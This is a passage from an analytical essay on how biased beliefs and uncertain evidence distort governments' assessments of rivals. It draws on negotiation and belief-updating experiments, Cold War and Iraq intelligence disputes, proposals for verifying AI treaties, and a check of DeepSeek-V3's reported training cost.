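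### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit to look for a remedy. They recruited 98 MBA students, 70 from the University of Chicago and 28 from the University of Pennsylvania, whose results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class. All knew their roles before reading about the case. In 23 of the 49 pairs, both students then read a short warning that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and had to list the weaknesses in theirs.

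| | No exercise (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average number of rounds | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Across both groups, partners' predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten pairs that failed to settle.

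The bargaining range explains part of this. At the start, failing to settle would cost the two sides $50,000 in fees between them, so a pair with a smaller gap than that could find a settlement that both should have preferred to waiting for the judge. Each round without a deal reduced the fees a settlement could save by $10,000. By the second round a settlement saved only $40,000, which was less than the average gap in the pairs that failed, so a pair with that gap had only the first five minutes to find a deal. A pair with the average gap of the students who did no exercise had three rounds, and a pair with the average gap of those who had listed their weaknesses had five.

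This arithmetic assumes that the students cared only about money and believed their own predictions, but they may also have turned down profitable deals they thought unfair. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, treat biased ideas of fairness as an important cause of failed negotiations.

Babcock and colleagues describe another experiment in which they told participants about the bias, but this changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues did reduce overconfidence, by having people list reasons why their answers might be wrong. This evidence suggests that a ministry that wants a better estimate of a rival's AI would gain little from teaching its analysts about bias, and more from having them write out the case against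 their own assessment.

There are reasons to be careful with the figures in the table. Only one pair in the second group failed to settle, and the average gap in that group has a standard error of $6,091, so some bias may have survived the exercise. The warning also included a hint, since plaintiffs were told that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants were told that judges often award more. Students may have adjusted their predictions because of that hint rather than because they had thought harder about the evidence. The failure of the earlier attempt to inform people is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

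Babcock and colleagues doubt that experienced negotiators would do better than students, and point to evidence of self-serving bias among trial lawyers and people who negotiate teachers' contracts. To learn from experience, a litigant would have to go to trial repeatedly, do worse than expected each time, and blame their own judgment instead of an unfair judge. Someone who assesses foreign AI programmes has less chance to learn than a litigant, because nobody rules on most of the claims. Landeo also concludes that the bias generally persists despite experience and attempts to remove it, so the success of the list of weaknesses looks like an exception.

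In a study of teachers' contracts in Pennsylvania, Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked union and school board representatives which other districts were comparable to their own. Each side can make its demands look reasonable by choosing favorable comparisons. They found that bias in these choices was related to failed negotiations. As Autor points out, this was not an experiment. The representatives may have named districts for tactical reasons without believing they were comparable, and some third factor may have caused both the different lists and the strikes. The same doubt arises when two governments choose different tests to compare their AI models, because an outsider cannot easily tell a tactical choice from a sincere one.

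A biased belief can also benefit the person who holds it. Landeo describes a model by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino in which the bias works as a commitment device for the side that receives a settlement offer. Someone who sincerely overrates their case will refuse offers that a realistic person would take, but they also run a higher risk of ending up in court.

### When expectations shape the evidence

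In the Texas case the evidence was fixed, so only its interpretation could be biased. But people who already hold a belief often collect the evidence themselves. Saul Kassin, Christine Goldstein and Kenneth Savitsky examined this with mock police interrogations in a 2003 study that Autor summarises. The experimenters had some participants take $100 from a locked cabinet and others only knock on the door of the room, and told all of them never to confess. They told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. Each interrogator then had to try to get a confession and decide whether the suspect was guilty.

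The interrogators' expectations substantially affected their conclusions. They also reported pressing harder, and trying harder to get a confession, when the suspect was actually innocent. Other participants listened to recordings of the interviews and judged 42% of the guilty suspects and 28% of the innocent ones to be guilty, so a guilty verdict had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The listeners judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence. This 10-point difference could more easily be due to chance (p just under 0.08), but it is not much smaller than the 14-point difference between guilty and innocent suspects.

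AI testers have a similar problem, mainly when a test fails. Testers who expect a model to be weak may stop early and report a failure when more work would have led to a success. If they work for a government that believes its rival is behind, their result will confirm what the government already thought, and readers of the report will not see how much the testers' expectation affected the result.

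### Predicting how evidence will move the other side

A negotiator deciding whether to offer evidence has to guess how it will change the other side's beliefs. Navin Kartik and colleagues worked out in 2021 what Bayes' rule implies for such guesses. Suppose a believer gives a claim a probability of 60%, a doubter gives it 10%, and the doubter is about to see the result of a test that is right 90% of the time. A positive result would raise the doubter's probability to 50%, and a negative one would lower it to about 1%. The believer thinks a positive result is 58% likely, and so expects the doubter to end up, on average, at about 30%.

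The doubter can make the same calculation about the believer, and both can repeat it for a less accurate test.

| Accuracy of the test | Where the believer expects the doubter to move from 10% | Where the doubter expects the believer to move from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12% | 56% |
| 90% | 30% | 28% |

When two parties start with different priors, each expects the evidence to bring the other closer to its own view, and expects a better test to move the other further. Yildiz's negotiators who hold out until events persuade their opponents rely on the same expectation. If the two parties started with the same prior, neither would expect the test to move the other in any particular direction.

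In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) examined whether people make predictions of this kind. They recruited about 600 Americans online and used twelve true or false statements, some neutral and some politically charged. One was that rhino horn is made of keratin, the protein in hair and nails. Another was that the United States spent more than 10% of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid. Participants gave the probability that a statement was true, saw a signal with a known accuracy of 65% or 90%, and then gave a new probability.

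About a third of the participants did only this. Another third then predicted an earlier participant's new probability, knowing that person's prior and the signal they had seen. The rest predicted the average new probability of a group of earlier participants, knowing the prior and the accuracy but not the signals. One participant in five could win a $10 bonus for an accurate answer.

People who shared the others' prior mostly expected no systematic movement, as the theory predicts, except for an average shift of about 5 percentage points with the more accurate signal. People who disagreed with the others expected the evidence to bring them closer, even on political statements. But they expected hardly more movement from a source that was right 90% of the time than from one right 65% of the time. In the table, the same change in accuracy raises the doubter's expected movement from about 2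 percentage points to about 20.

Economists use the term underinference when people draw less from information than Bayes' rule implies they should. Agranov and Detkova found that participants expected others to reason much as they did, but exaggerated one error. Participants gave too little weight to the prior and thought others would give it even less, which underestimated the weight others actually gave it. The conclusions they predicted for others therefore varied too little, however accurate the source was. A smaller part of the error came from predicting how often each signal would come up. A consistent Bayesian would base this prediction only on their own prior, but participants partly adopted the other person's.

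A party that thinks this way has little reason to pay for a better test. If a government expects its rival to respond about equally to a rough check and an accurate one, it will choose the rough check, which is usually cheaper and less intrusive, or no check at all. Agranov and Detkova make a similar point about political arguments, where people may hold back information because they doubt that others would change their minds much.

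Participants who said they were certain still revised their beliefs when a signal contradicted them, and others expected them to. Under Bayes' rule they should not have, because a prior of 0% or 100% can never change: odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. So evidence may still be worth showing to an official who declares it impossible that a rival has caught up.

The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem between governments, which is that they often disagree about how accurate a signal is. Here, the experimenters told participants how accurate each signal was. The participants also gained nothing from changing anyone's opinion, so they had no reason to misrepresent what they knew.

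Longer chains of beliefs about other people's beliefs are even harder to update. In 2022, Piotr Evdokimov and Umberto Garfagnini ran a three-player game in which the first player reported a belief, the second reported what they thought the first believed, and the third reported what they thought the second thought. According to Agranov and Detkova, beliefs moved more slowly when the information was private than when it was public, and the players further along the chain often failed to learn. Deterrence depends on similar chains, because a government may need to know both what its rival can do and what the rival thinks the government believes about those capabilities.

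### Judging AI by what people find hard

People may also misread an AI system's test results. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, proposed that people judge AI with the model of ability they use for other people. In that model, anyone who can solve hard problems can solve easy ones, so failing an easy problem is a strong sign of low ability.

When judging people, it is reasonable to treat a failure on an easy question as stronger evidence than a failure on a hard one, and to do the reverse for successes. Suppose a strong student fails an easy question 2% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, while a weak student fails them 20% and 80% of the time. The weak student is then 10 times as likely as the strong one to fail the easy question, but only 1.6 times as likely to fail the hard one. The strong student is 2.5 times as likely as the weak one to answer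 the hard question correctly, but only about 1.2 times as likely to answer the easy one correctly.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 questions from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard people found each one. ChatGPT answered 82% of them correctly, compared with 67% for the human participants. Its success did not correlate with how hard people found the question, so a failure on a question people found easy was no more informative about ChatGPT than a failure on one they found hard.

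The researchers then paid people for accurate predictions. One group of 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers, and another group of 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. The first group's average prediction, that ChatGPT would get 80% right, was very accurate. But they expected too much of it on easy questions and too little on hard ones, so their predictions for particular questions explained only 0.2% of the variation in its performance, whereas predictions about people explained 39% of the variation in theirs.

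Next, participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one question and revised their prediction for another. When the first question was hard for humans, a success raised their estimate more and a failure lowered it less. Participants judging a person reacted similarly. Dreyfuss and Raux call this overinference, because people drew more from ChatGPT's results than the results supported. Agranov and Detkova's participants made the opposite error when they failed to allow for a source's accuracy. People may therefore react strongly to an AI result that reveals little, even if they react too weakly to other evidence.

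When a company announces that its model has solved a problem that most mathematicians cannot solve, many people will conclude that the model can also do easier work. Many who read about a silly mistake by the same model will conclude that it cannot do anything difficult. Either conclusion could be wrong, because the tasks that are difficult for a person may not be the ones that are difficult for the model. A government that watches a rival's demonstrations could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rival's model.

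The experiment tested only ChatGPT, in a version from 2024 or earlier, on one school subject. Later systems may fail differently, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that human difficulty is always a bad guide. They also leave open whether it is a mistake to rely on it before seeing how a system performs. Someone who knows little about a new technology might reasonably start by assuming that what is hard for people is hard for it, especially since developers train these systems on human data.

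Such beliefs can survive because people who act on them stop collecting evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux model a firm that may replace a worker with AI on easy tasks, hard tasks or both. A firm that judges AI as it would judge a person never settles on using it for only one kind of task, even when that would be the most profitable choice. It adopts AI later than it should, and then also uses it for tasks the worker did better. Before it adopts the system, the firm sees few results that could prove it wrong.

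## Three precedents: the missile gap, Soviet test yields and Iraq's weapons

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer before anyone guesses, but a government judging a rival's weapons may not learn it for years. The answer did emerge in three disputes, over the number of Soviet missiles in 1961, the size of Soviet nuclear tests after 1974, and Iraq's banned weapons in 2002 and 2003. Declassified papers and official inquiries show what people had believed beforehand.

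### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a disparity known as the "missile gap".

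Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he claimed that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the CIA, reports that the agency's analysts had little new evidence that winter, yet by June they had accepted the claim as fact. The Soviet Union had tested ICBMs, but Khrushchev could have claimed mass production whether or not it was true. By mid-1960 the country had four launchers.

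The analysts did learn something from the tests. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but by late August the Soviet Union had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace rather than rushing, and the intelligence agencies adopted this view. The analysts' bigger mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would deploy large numbers of the missile it kept testing. The tests were good evidence that the missile worked, but poor evidence of how many launchers were being built. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few because the missile was huge, needed enormous support facilities and could not hold its fuel for long.

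American intelligence agencies give the president their joint view in national intelligence estimates, and an agency that disagrees can add a dissent. The estimate of August 1960 contained 36 dissenting footnotes. The director of the CIA thought a Soviet programme reaching 400 launchers by mid-1963 was closest to the truth, while the Air Force preferred one reaching 700 and the Army and Navy one reaching 200, according to the text in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. A CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives their forecasts for mid-1961 as 150 for the CIA director, 200 for the Air Force and 50 for the Army and Navy. All these forecasts fell over the next year, but by different amounts.

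| Agency | August 1960 forecast for mid-1961 | June 1961 estimate | September 1961 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| State Department | Between 150 and 200 | 75–125 | 10–25 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | "A few" | 10–25 |
| Air Force | 200 | At least 120 | About 50 |

Later analysis put the true number at 4 in mid-1961 and 38 a year later.

In June 1961 the agencies still could not confirm a single ICBM launch site outside the test range. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) sets out their disagreement about what this meant. The missile weighed up to 500,000 pounds, about twice the weight of the American Atlas, and depended heavily on railways. The Army and Navy argued that American intelligence would have noticed any substantial effort to build launchers for it, so the lack of evidence was a sign that the Soviet Union had built few or none. The Air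 Force replied that Soviet secrecy was extreme and American coverage only partial, so the agencies should expect to find only a small part of the programme. It thought it had reasonably good evidence of 10 to 15 operational complexes and was studying about 20 more areas. It was sure that if some of these proved to be mistakes, others would replace them. The majority could not tell whether the force was small or well hidden.

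How much an empty search tells us depends on how likely it was to miss every site in a large programme. The majority thought that 50 to 100 launchers would mean 10 to 15 complexes. Suppose there were 12, placed at random, and cameras had covered a tenth of the likely territory. The chance of missing all 12 would be $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, so an empty search would be only weak evidence against a large force. If the cameras had covered half the territory, the chance would be $0.5^{12}$, or about 1 in 4,000.

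For years, American aerial photography covered very little of the Soviet Union. The U-2 spy plane could photograph only a strip of the country at a time, and President Eisenhower halted its flights there for 16 months at the height of the missile gap controversy. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on a mission whose targets included two suspected ICBM sites. That August, the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an essay for a CIA collection of documents.

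By September 1961 the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the territory most likely to contain ICBMs. The new national estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lists three complexes under construction, a possible fourth, and a fifth site that analysts could neither confirm nor rule out. Many suspected areas turned out to contain no ICBM complex, and two of the five places on the new list had not previously been suspected.

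Besides the photographs, the agencies had a new report from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the United States and Britain. In spring 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and the Soviet ICBM force practically nonexistent. Tests had also revealed that the Soviet Union was developing a smaller missile, which gave it a reason not to build many launchers for the old one. Parkinson and Potter think that Penkovsky's word would not have been enough by itself. The agencies completed their June estimate a few weeks after his report, and it still gave a range of 50 to 100.

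On 6 September the CIA's acting director, Cabell (1961), told the White House in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that this estimate was probably too high. Two weeks later the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25. According to the State Department's notes on the document, only the Air Force dissented, and the FBI abstained because the subject was outside its remit.

The evidence led the Air Force to cut its figure by more than half, but the majority cut its estimate by a larger proportion. The Air Force's figure was 1.6 times the midpoint of the majority's range in June and nearly three times the midpoint in September. To support its higher figure, the Air Force argued, among other things, that the Soviet Union was still firing the old missile, that it could adapt its new launch pads to take that missile, and that its aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force. The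 last argument was weak because a government bluffing about its missiles would also act aggressively.

Bird and Bird point out that the Air Force, which exaggerated the most, was also the service most likely to benefit from a large Soviet threat. It ran the American ICBM programme, and a missile gap was an argument for giving it more money. The Army and Navy were competing for the same budget, so a low estimate suited them. Budget interests may therefore partly explain why they came closest to the truth, as well as why the Air Force was furthest from it. Even the Army and Navy's forecast of 50 was more than ten times too high.

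Part of the dispute was about what the estimate should measure. In January 1960 the secretary of defence, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. His predecessor had testified a year earlier that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senators suspected the administration of changing the measure to get a more favourable result, and they cross-examined the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, who replied that the agency had also obtained more evidence. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief still wanted the estimate to give the largest force that the evidence allowed. He put this at 200 launchers, although he thought 100 more likely.

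The new evidence did not reduce every estimate. In June the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. In September they held to that number with greater confidence, though they had learned that the missiles they had believed to be mobile were at fixed sites.

The photographs also improved the forecasts for a while. Because analysts could now see how far construction had got and work out how long it took, they predicted 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force predicted 250. The true number was 91. But the photographs could not show Soviet decisions to build more launchers, and later in the decade the agencies tended to predict too few. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes this to a failure to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American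 missile deployments.

### Soviet test yields

The United States had plenty of measurements of Soviet nuclear tests, and the dispute was over how to convert them into yields. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify it for 16 years, though both said they would respect the limit. American scientists could not visit the Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields from seismic waves recorded abroad.

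Seismologists relate the magnitude $m$ of an explosion to its yield $Y$ by a formula of the form

$$m = a + b \log_{10} Y$$

The slope $b$ gives the rise in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. The constant $a$ depends on the rock under the test site. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) explains that the United States had published the yields of enough of its own explosions for scientists to work out the formula for Nevada. But that formula overestimates yields when applied to the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Seismologists calculate this magnitude from fast waves called P waves, and the upper mantle under Nevada absorbs more of them than the mantle under the Soviet site does, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan.

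If the Soviet site adds a bias of $\beta$ to the magnitude, the Nevada formula overestimates the yield by a factor of $10^{\beta/b}$. With a slope of 0.75 and a bias of 0.35, the factor is $10^{0.47}$, or about 2.9. A Soviet test exactly at the limit would then look like one of 440 kilotons.

Small differences in the assumed bias could determine whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, some Soviet tests appeared to be around 300 kilotons until the Carter administration introduced a correction for the bias in 1977. With a slope of 0.75, a test that appears to be 300 kilotons has the following true yield.

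| Assumed bias in magnitude | True yield | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 kilotons | No |
| 0.10 | 221 kilotons | No |
| 0.23 | 148 kilotons | Barely |
| 0.35 | 102 kilotons | Yes |

From 1984 the Reagan administration officially called a number of Soviet tests a likely violation of the treaty. Evernden and Marsh said it made this charge because the differences between the two sites had not been properly allowed for. The Heritage Foundation thought the pattern of tests strongly suggested violations, and saw the correction as a way for the administration to avoid challenging Moscow.

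The correction turned apparent violations into compliance, and the government adopting it wanted good relations with the other side, so suspicion was reasonable. But the correction had a physical basis, and scientists could test it with other evidence. Seismologists also estimated yields from surface waves, which they used to recalibrate the formula for the Kazakh site. By this method, the seven largest Soviet tests there between 1976 and 1982 had almost the same yield, close to 150 kilotons. This pattern fits a country testing its biggest bombs right up to a limit it meant to respect, because a country ignoring the limit would have no obvious reason to stop at the same yield each time.

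Random error also made some compliant tests look like violations. If a method is as likely to overestimate a yield as to underestimate it, half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear to exceed the limit. A few readings of 170 or 180 kilotons are therefore much weaker evidence of cheating than they seem, and the whole distribution of estimates is more informative. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), for example, estimated yields for all 96 known explosions at the Shagan River site in Kazakhstan between 1965 and 1988, using a global network of instruments and three measures of an explosion's size. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

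In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The visitors could lower a cable into the ground near the bomb and record how quickly the shock wave crushed it. The speed of the shock wave depends on the yield, and the measurement is taken within metres of the explosion, so the absorption of waves deep under Kazakhstan does not affect it. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so scientists could check the constant $a$ for the Soviet site by comparing the seismic magnitude there with an independently measured yield. The same constant applied to earlier tests at the site, so one visit helped scientists judge those too.

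On 1 June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols for the treaty and for a companion agreement on peaceful explosions. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed them in a classified report of more than 100 pages, which covered the Soviet Union's past compliance and how it might evade the rules. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it came into force in December.

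Van der Vink and Paine say the negotiations changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance, but they also accuse opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainty in seismic monitoring. In their account, people who wanted to go on testing treated ordinary measurement error as a fatal flaw in the method. If so, better seismology alone would have changed few of those people's minds. The on-site measurement had an advantage with sincere doubters because it did not rely on the correction they distrusted. It is hard to know how much the on-site measurement contributed to the change in attitudes, since relations between the two governments were improving quickly for other reasons.

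### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had a record of deceiving inspectors. It had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite international inspections, which at the time concentrated on the facilities that governments declared (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Until 1995, it also denied having a biological weapons programme. So when American agencies stated in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, they had good reason to start from a high prior.

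UN inspectors returned that November after four years away, and carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before they left in March 2003. They found some empty chemical warheads and supervised the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. They found no stockpiles, including at sites that Western intelligence agencies had recommended, but could not account for everything that Iraq had once made. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council in February that one document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were missing. He warned against assuming that it existed, though he could not rule it out.

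Many officials in Washington and London thought the inspectors had found nothing because Iraq was good at hiding its weapons. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has stockpiles and thinks inspectors would miss them 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an empty search lowers the analyst's probability only to 89%. If the analyst instead thinks inspectors would miss them 20% of the time, the probability falls to 64%.

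Both analysts reason correctly from their assumptions about concealment. But a failed search should not make either of them more confident that the weapons exist, because inspectors are at least as likely to find nothing in a country without weapons as in one with them. Anyone who would count a discovery as evidence for the weapons must count a failed search as at least slight evidence against them. If someone takes both results as confirmation, no inspection can change their belief. An analyst who attributes every empty site to better concealment, and so assumes a higher miss rate after each search, is in nearly the same position.

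A Senate inquiry in 2004 concluded that groupthink had led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and to play down evidence that Iraq had no active weapons programmes. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb criticised analysts for in effect demanding proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. It also found that they had probably misread satellite photographs of suspected chemical sites. The United States had begun photographing the sites more often, so analysts saw more activity and took it as a sign that Iraq was doing more.

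Perhaps no fair reading of the evidence would have led to the right answer. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had secretly destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had poor records of the destruction, so even an honest account would have looked incomplete.

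Iraq also had a reason to leave others unsure whether it had weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that the stockpiles did not exist. Its head, Charles Duelfer, concluded from interviews with Saddam Hussein and his officials that Saddam had wanted UN sanctions lifted but had also wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought for most of the 1980s, to remain uncertain about his weapons. He could not prove to the United States that he had disarmed without also proving it to Iran. Some of his own senior officers believed the weapons existed.

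This incentive makes evasive behaviour much weaker evidence of guilt. If a government with hidden weapons would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time and one without them would do so only 30% of the time, obstruction has a likelihood ratio of 3. But if the government without weapons also needs to frighten a neighbour, it might obstruct inspectors 70% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.3. The US Air Force made a similar mistake in 1961 when it inferred missiles from Khrushchev's aggressiveness. In both cases, analysts gave too little weight to the possibility that a weak government was pretending to be strong.

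### What carries over to AI

Baker studied how governments have verified nuclear agreements in order to judge whether they could verify agreements on AI. The nuclear record is encouraging. The strongest systems for checking non-proliferation, American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests have had no known major failures, and they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. But the sample is small. If there were three attempts, a system that catches only 37% of violations would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. Undiscovered violations would also be missing from the record.

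The earlier, weaker systems failed, mostly by missing facilities that governments had not declared. Policymakers strengthened them after the shock of Iraq's nuclear programme. Inspections also expanded in stages, from research reactors to all the nuclear facilities in a country. The two superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker recommends a similar approach to AI, with governments starting with a limited system that they can extend quickly if they later find the political will.

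Under the proposal, inspectors would check compliance with rules on training large models with specialised chips, partly through mechanisms built into the chips. Companies and governments may worry that inspectors will steal data or software. Baker points out that nearly all states have agreed to reveal where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. But inspectors would still need ways to check chips without exposing what the chips compute, and in 2023 these needed more research. By rough calculations, the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. Baker also thought that states would be less willing to pay for AI verification because they gave AI security a fairly low priority, though this could change as the risks became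 more pressing.

Even a system that worked as Baker hopes would show whether states were obeying a rule about training, not whose models were better. In 1961 the number of launchers was close to what American planners wanted to know, but the number of chips is not a close measure of what a model can do. Comparing models is more like the dispute over Soviet test yields. If testers develop a test on their own country's models, it may overstate or understate the ability of foreign ones, and more results from the same test will not reveal the error. The two sides would need an independent measurement of at least one foreign model, as they had for the Soviet explosion of 1988.

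## DeepSeek's training cost and the size of China's chip supply

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight language model called V3 and published a figure for its training cost. Nobody can check that figure by running the model. A month later investors took the figure as a sign that advanced AI would need far fewer chips than they had expected. Nvidia, the American company that supplies most AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value.

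### What the $5.6 million covered

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China after the United States banned sales of its H100 there in 2022. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Teaching it to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final stage took 5,000. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed about eight weeks for all of this. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

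DeepSeek stated that this figure covered only the official training run and left out its earlier research and experiments. The figure presumably also left out the cost of a reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's final training stage. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* adds that nobody at the publication knew whether $2 was the going rate in China.

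V3's training cost was public for a month before markets reacted. On 26 December the programmer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, called it by far the most interesting detail. In January DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and people began to cite V3's figure as the cost of R1 or of everything the company had done. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* attributes a one-day loss of about $600 billion in Nvidia's value to the belief that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a fraction of its rivals' resources.

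Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* points out that the figures investors were comparing weren't equivalent. DeepSeek had given the computing cost of one training run, while nobody outside the American companies knew what their executives counted as training costs. Research staff account for 29–49% of development costs in one breakdown, and DeepSeek's figure includes no salaries. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the claim "misleading" because it left out research. That criticism is fair for the headlines, but DeepSeek had disclosed the omission right after giving the figure.

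It is hard to say how much of Nvidia's fall was due to the cost claim, because the figure had already been published. R1's quality and the public's interest in it were new.

### What the arithmetic can check

An outsider can check whether the stated hours would have been enough for the stated work. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to compute the model's output and four to work out how to adjust it. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them, in this case 37 billion, for each token. The total is therefore

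$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

2.788 million hours is about 10 billion seconds, so each chip would have done about 330 trillion operations a second. If the H800s were the version that matches the H100 in computing speed, they were rated at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and ran at a third of that, which is ordinary for a large training run.

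The same calculation works for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that uses all its parameters for every token.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | About 15 trillion |
| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Stated GPU-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million |
| Operations per chip per second | About 330 trillion | About 330 trillion |

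Meta's model took 11 times as many chip-hours to train as DeepSeek's and used 11 times as many parameters for each token. DeepSeek's low figure therefore depends on its model using only 37 billion parameters for each token, which anyone can confirm from the published model, and not on its chips having worked unusually fast.

If anything, DeepSeek's chips should have been faster than Meta's, because DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chips process more quickly. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* explains that this less than doubles the speed, because developers convert only part of the work. DeepSeek's engineers also had to work around the slower connections between H800s. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calls the stated numbers "if anything high" for a model of this design. A general cost formula in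 *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

The number of tokens is the weak point, because a finished model contains no record of how much text it was trained on. But if DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the run would have taken about 5.6 million GPU hours and cost about $11 million, which would still have been remarkably cheap.

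The calculation is much weaker evidence about which chips DeepSeek used and how many it had. An H100 computes as fast as an H800 and differs mainly in its faster connections to other chips, so the result would be the same for a run on banned H100s. The calculation also leaves out chips that DeepSeek used for experiments or failed runs. A company with 50,000 chips could have published the same report as a company with 2,048, so the report's likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that DeepSeek had hidden chips is about 1.

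Another developer could test the cost claim by training a similar model from DeepSeek's description and counting the GPU hours, though the company did not publish its training data. This would cost a few million dollars if the claim is right. A success would show that the run was possible at that price, which few specialists doubted.

### Fifty thousand chips

The best-known rival figure came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. In *DeepSeek Debates*, published on 31 January, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They thought about 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that had founded it, and the two used them for trading, research, and training and running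 models. The public part of the report gives few sources for these counts and refers readers to another SemiAnalysis product for more detail.

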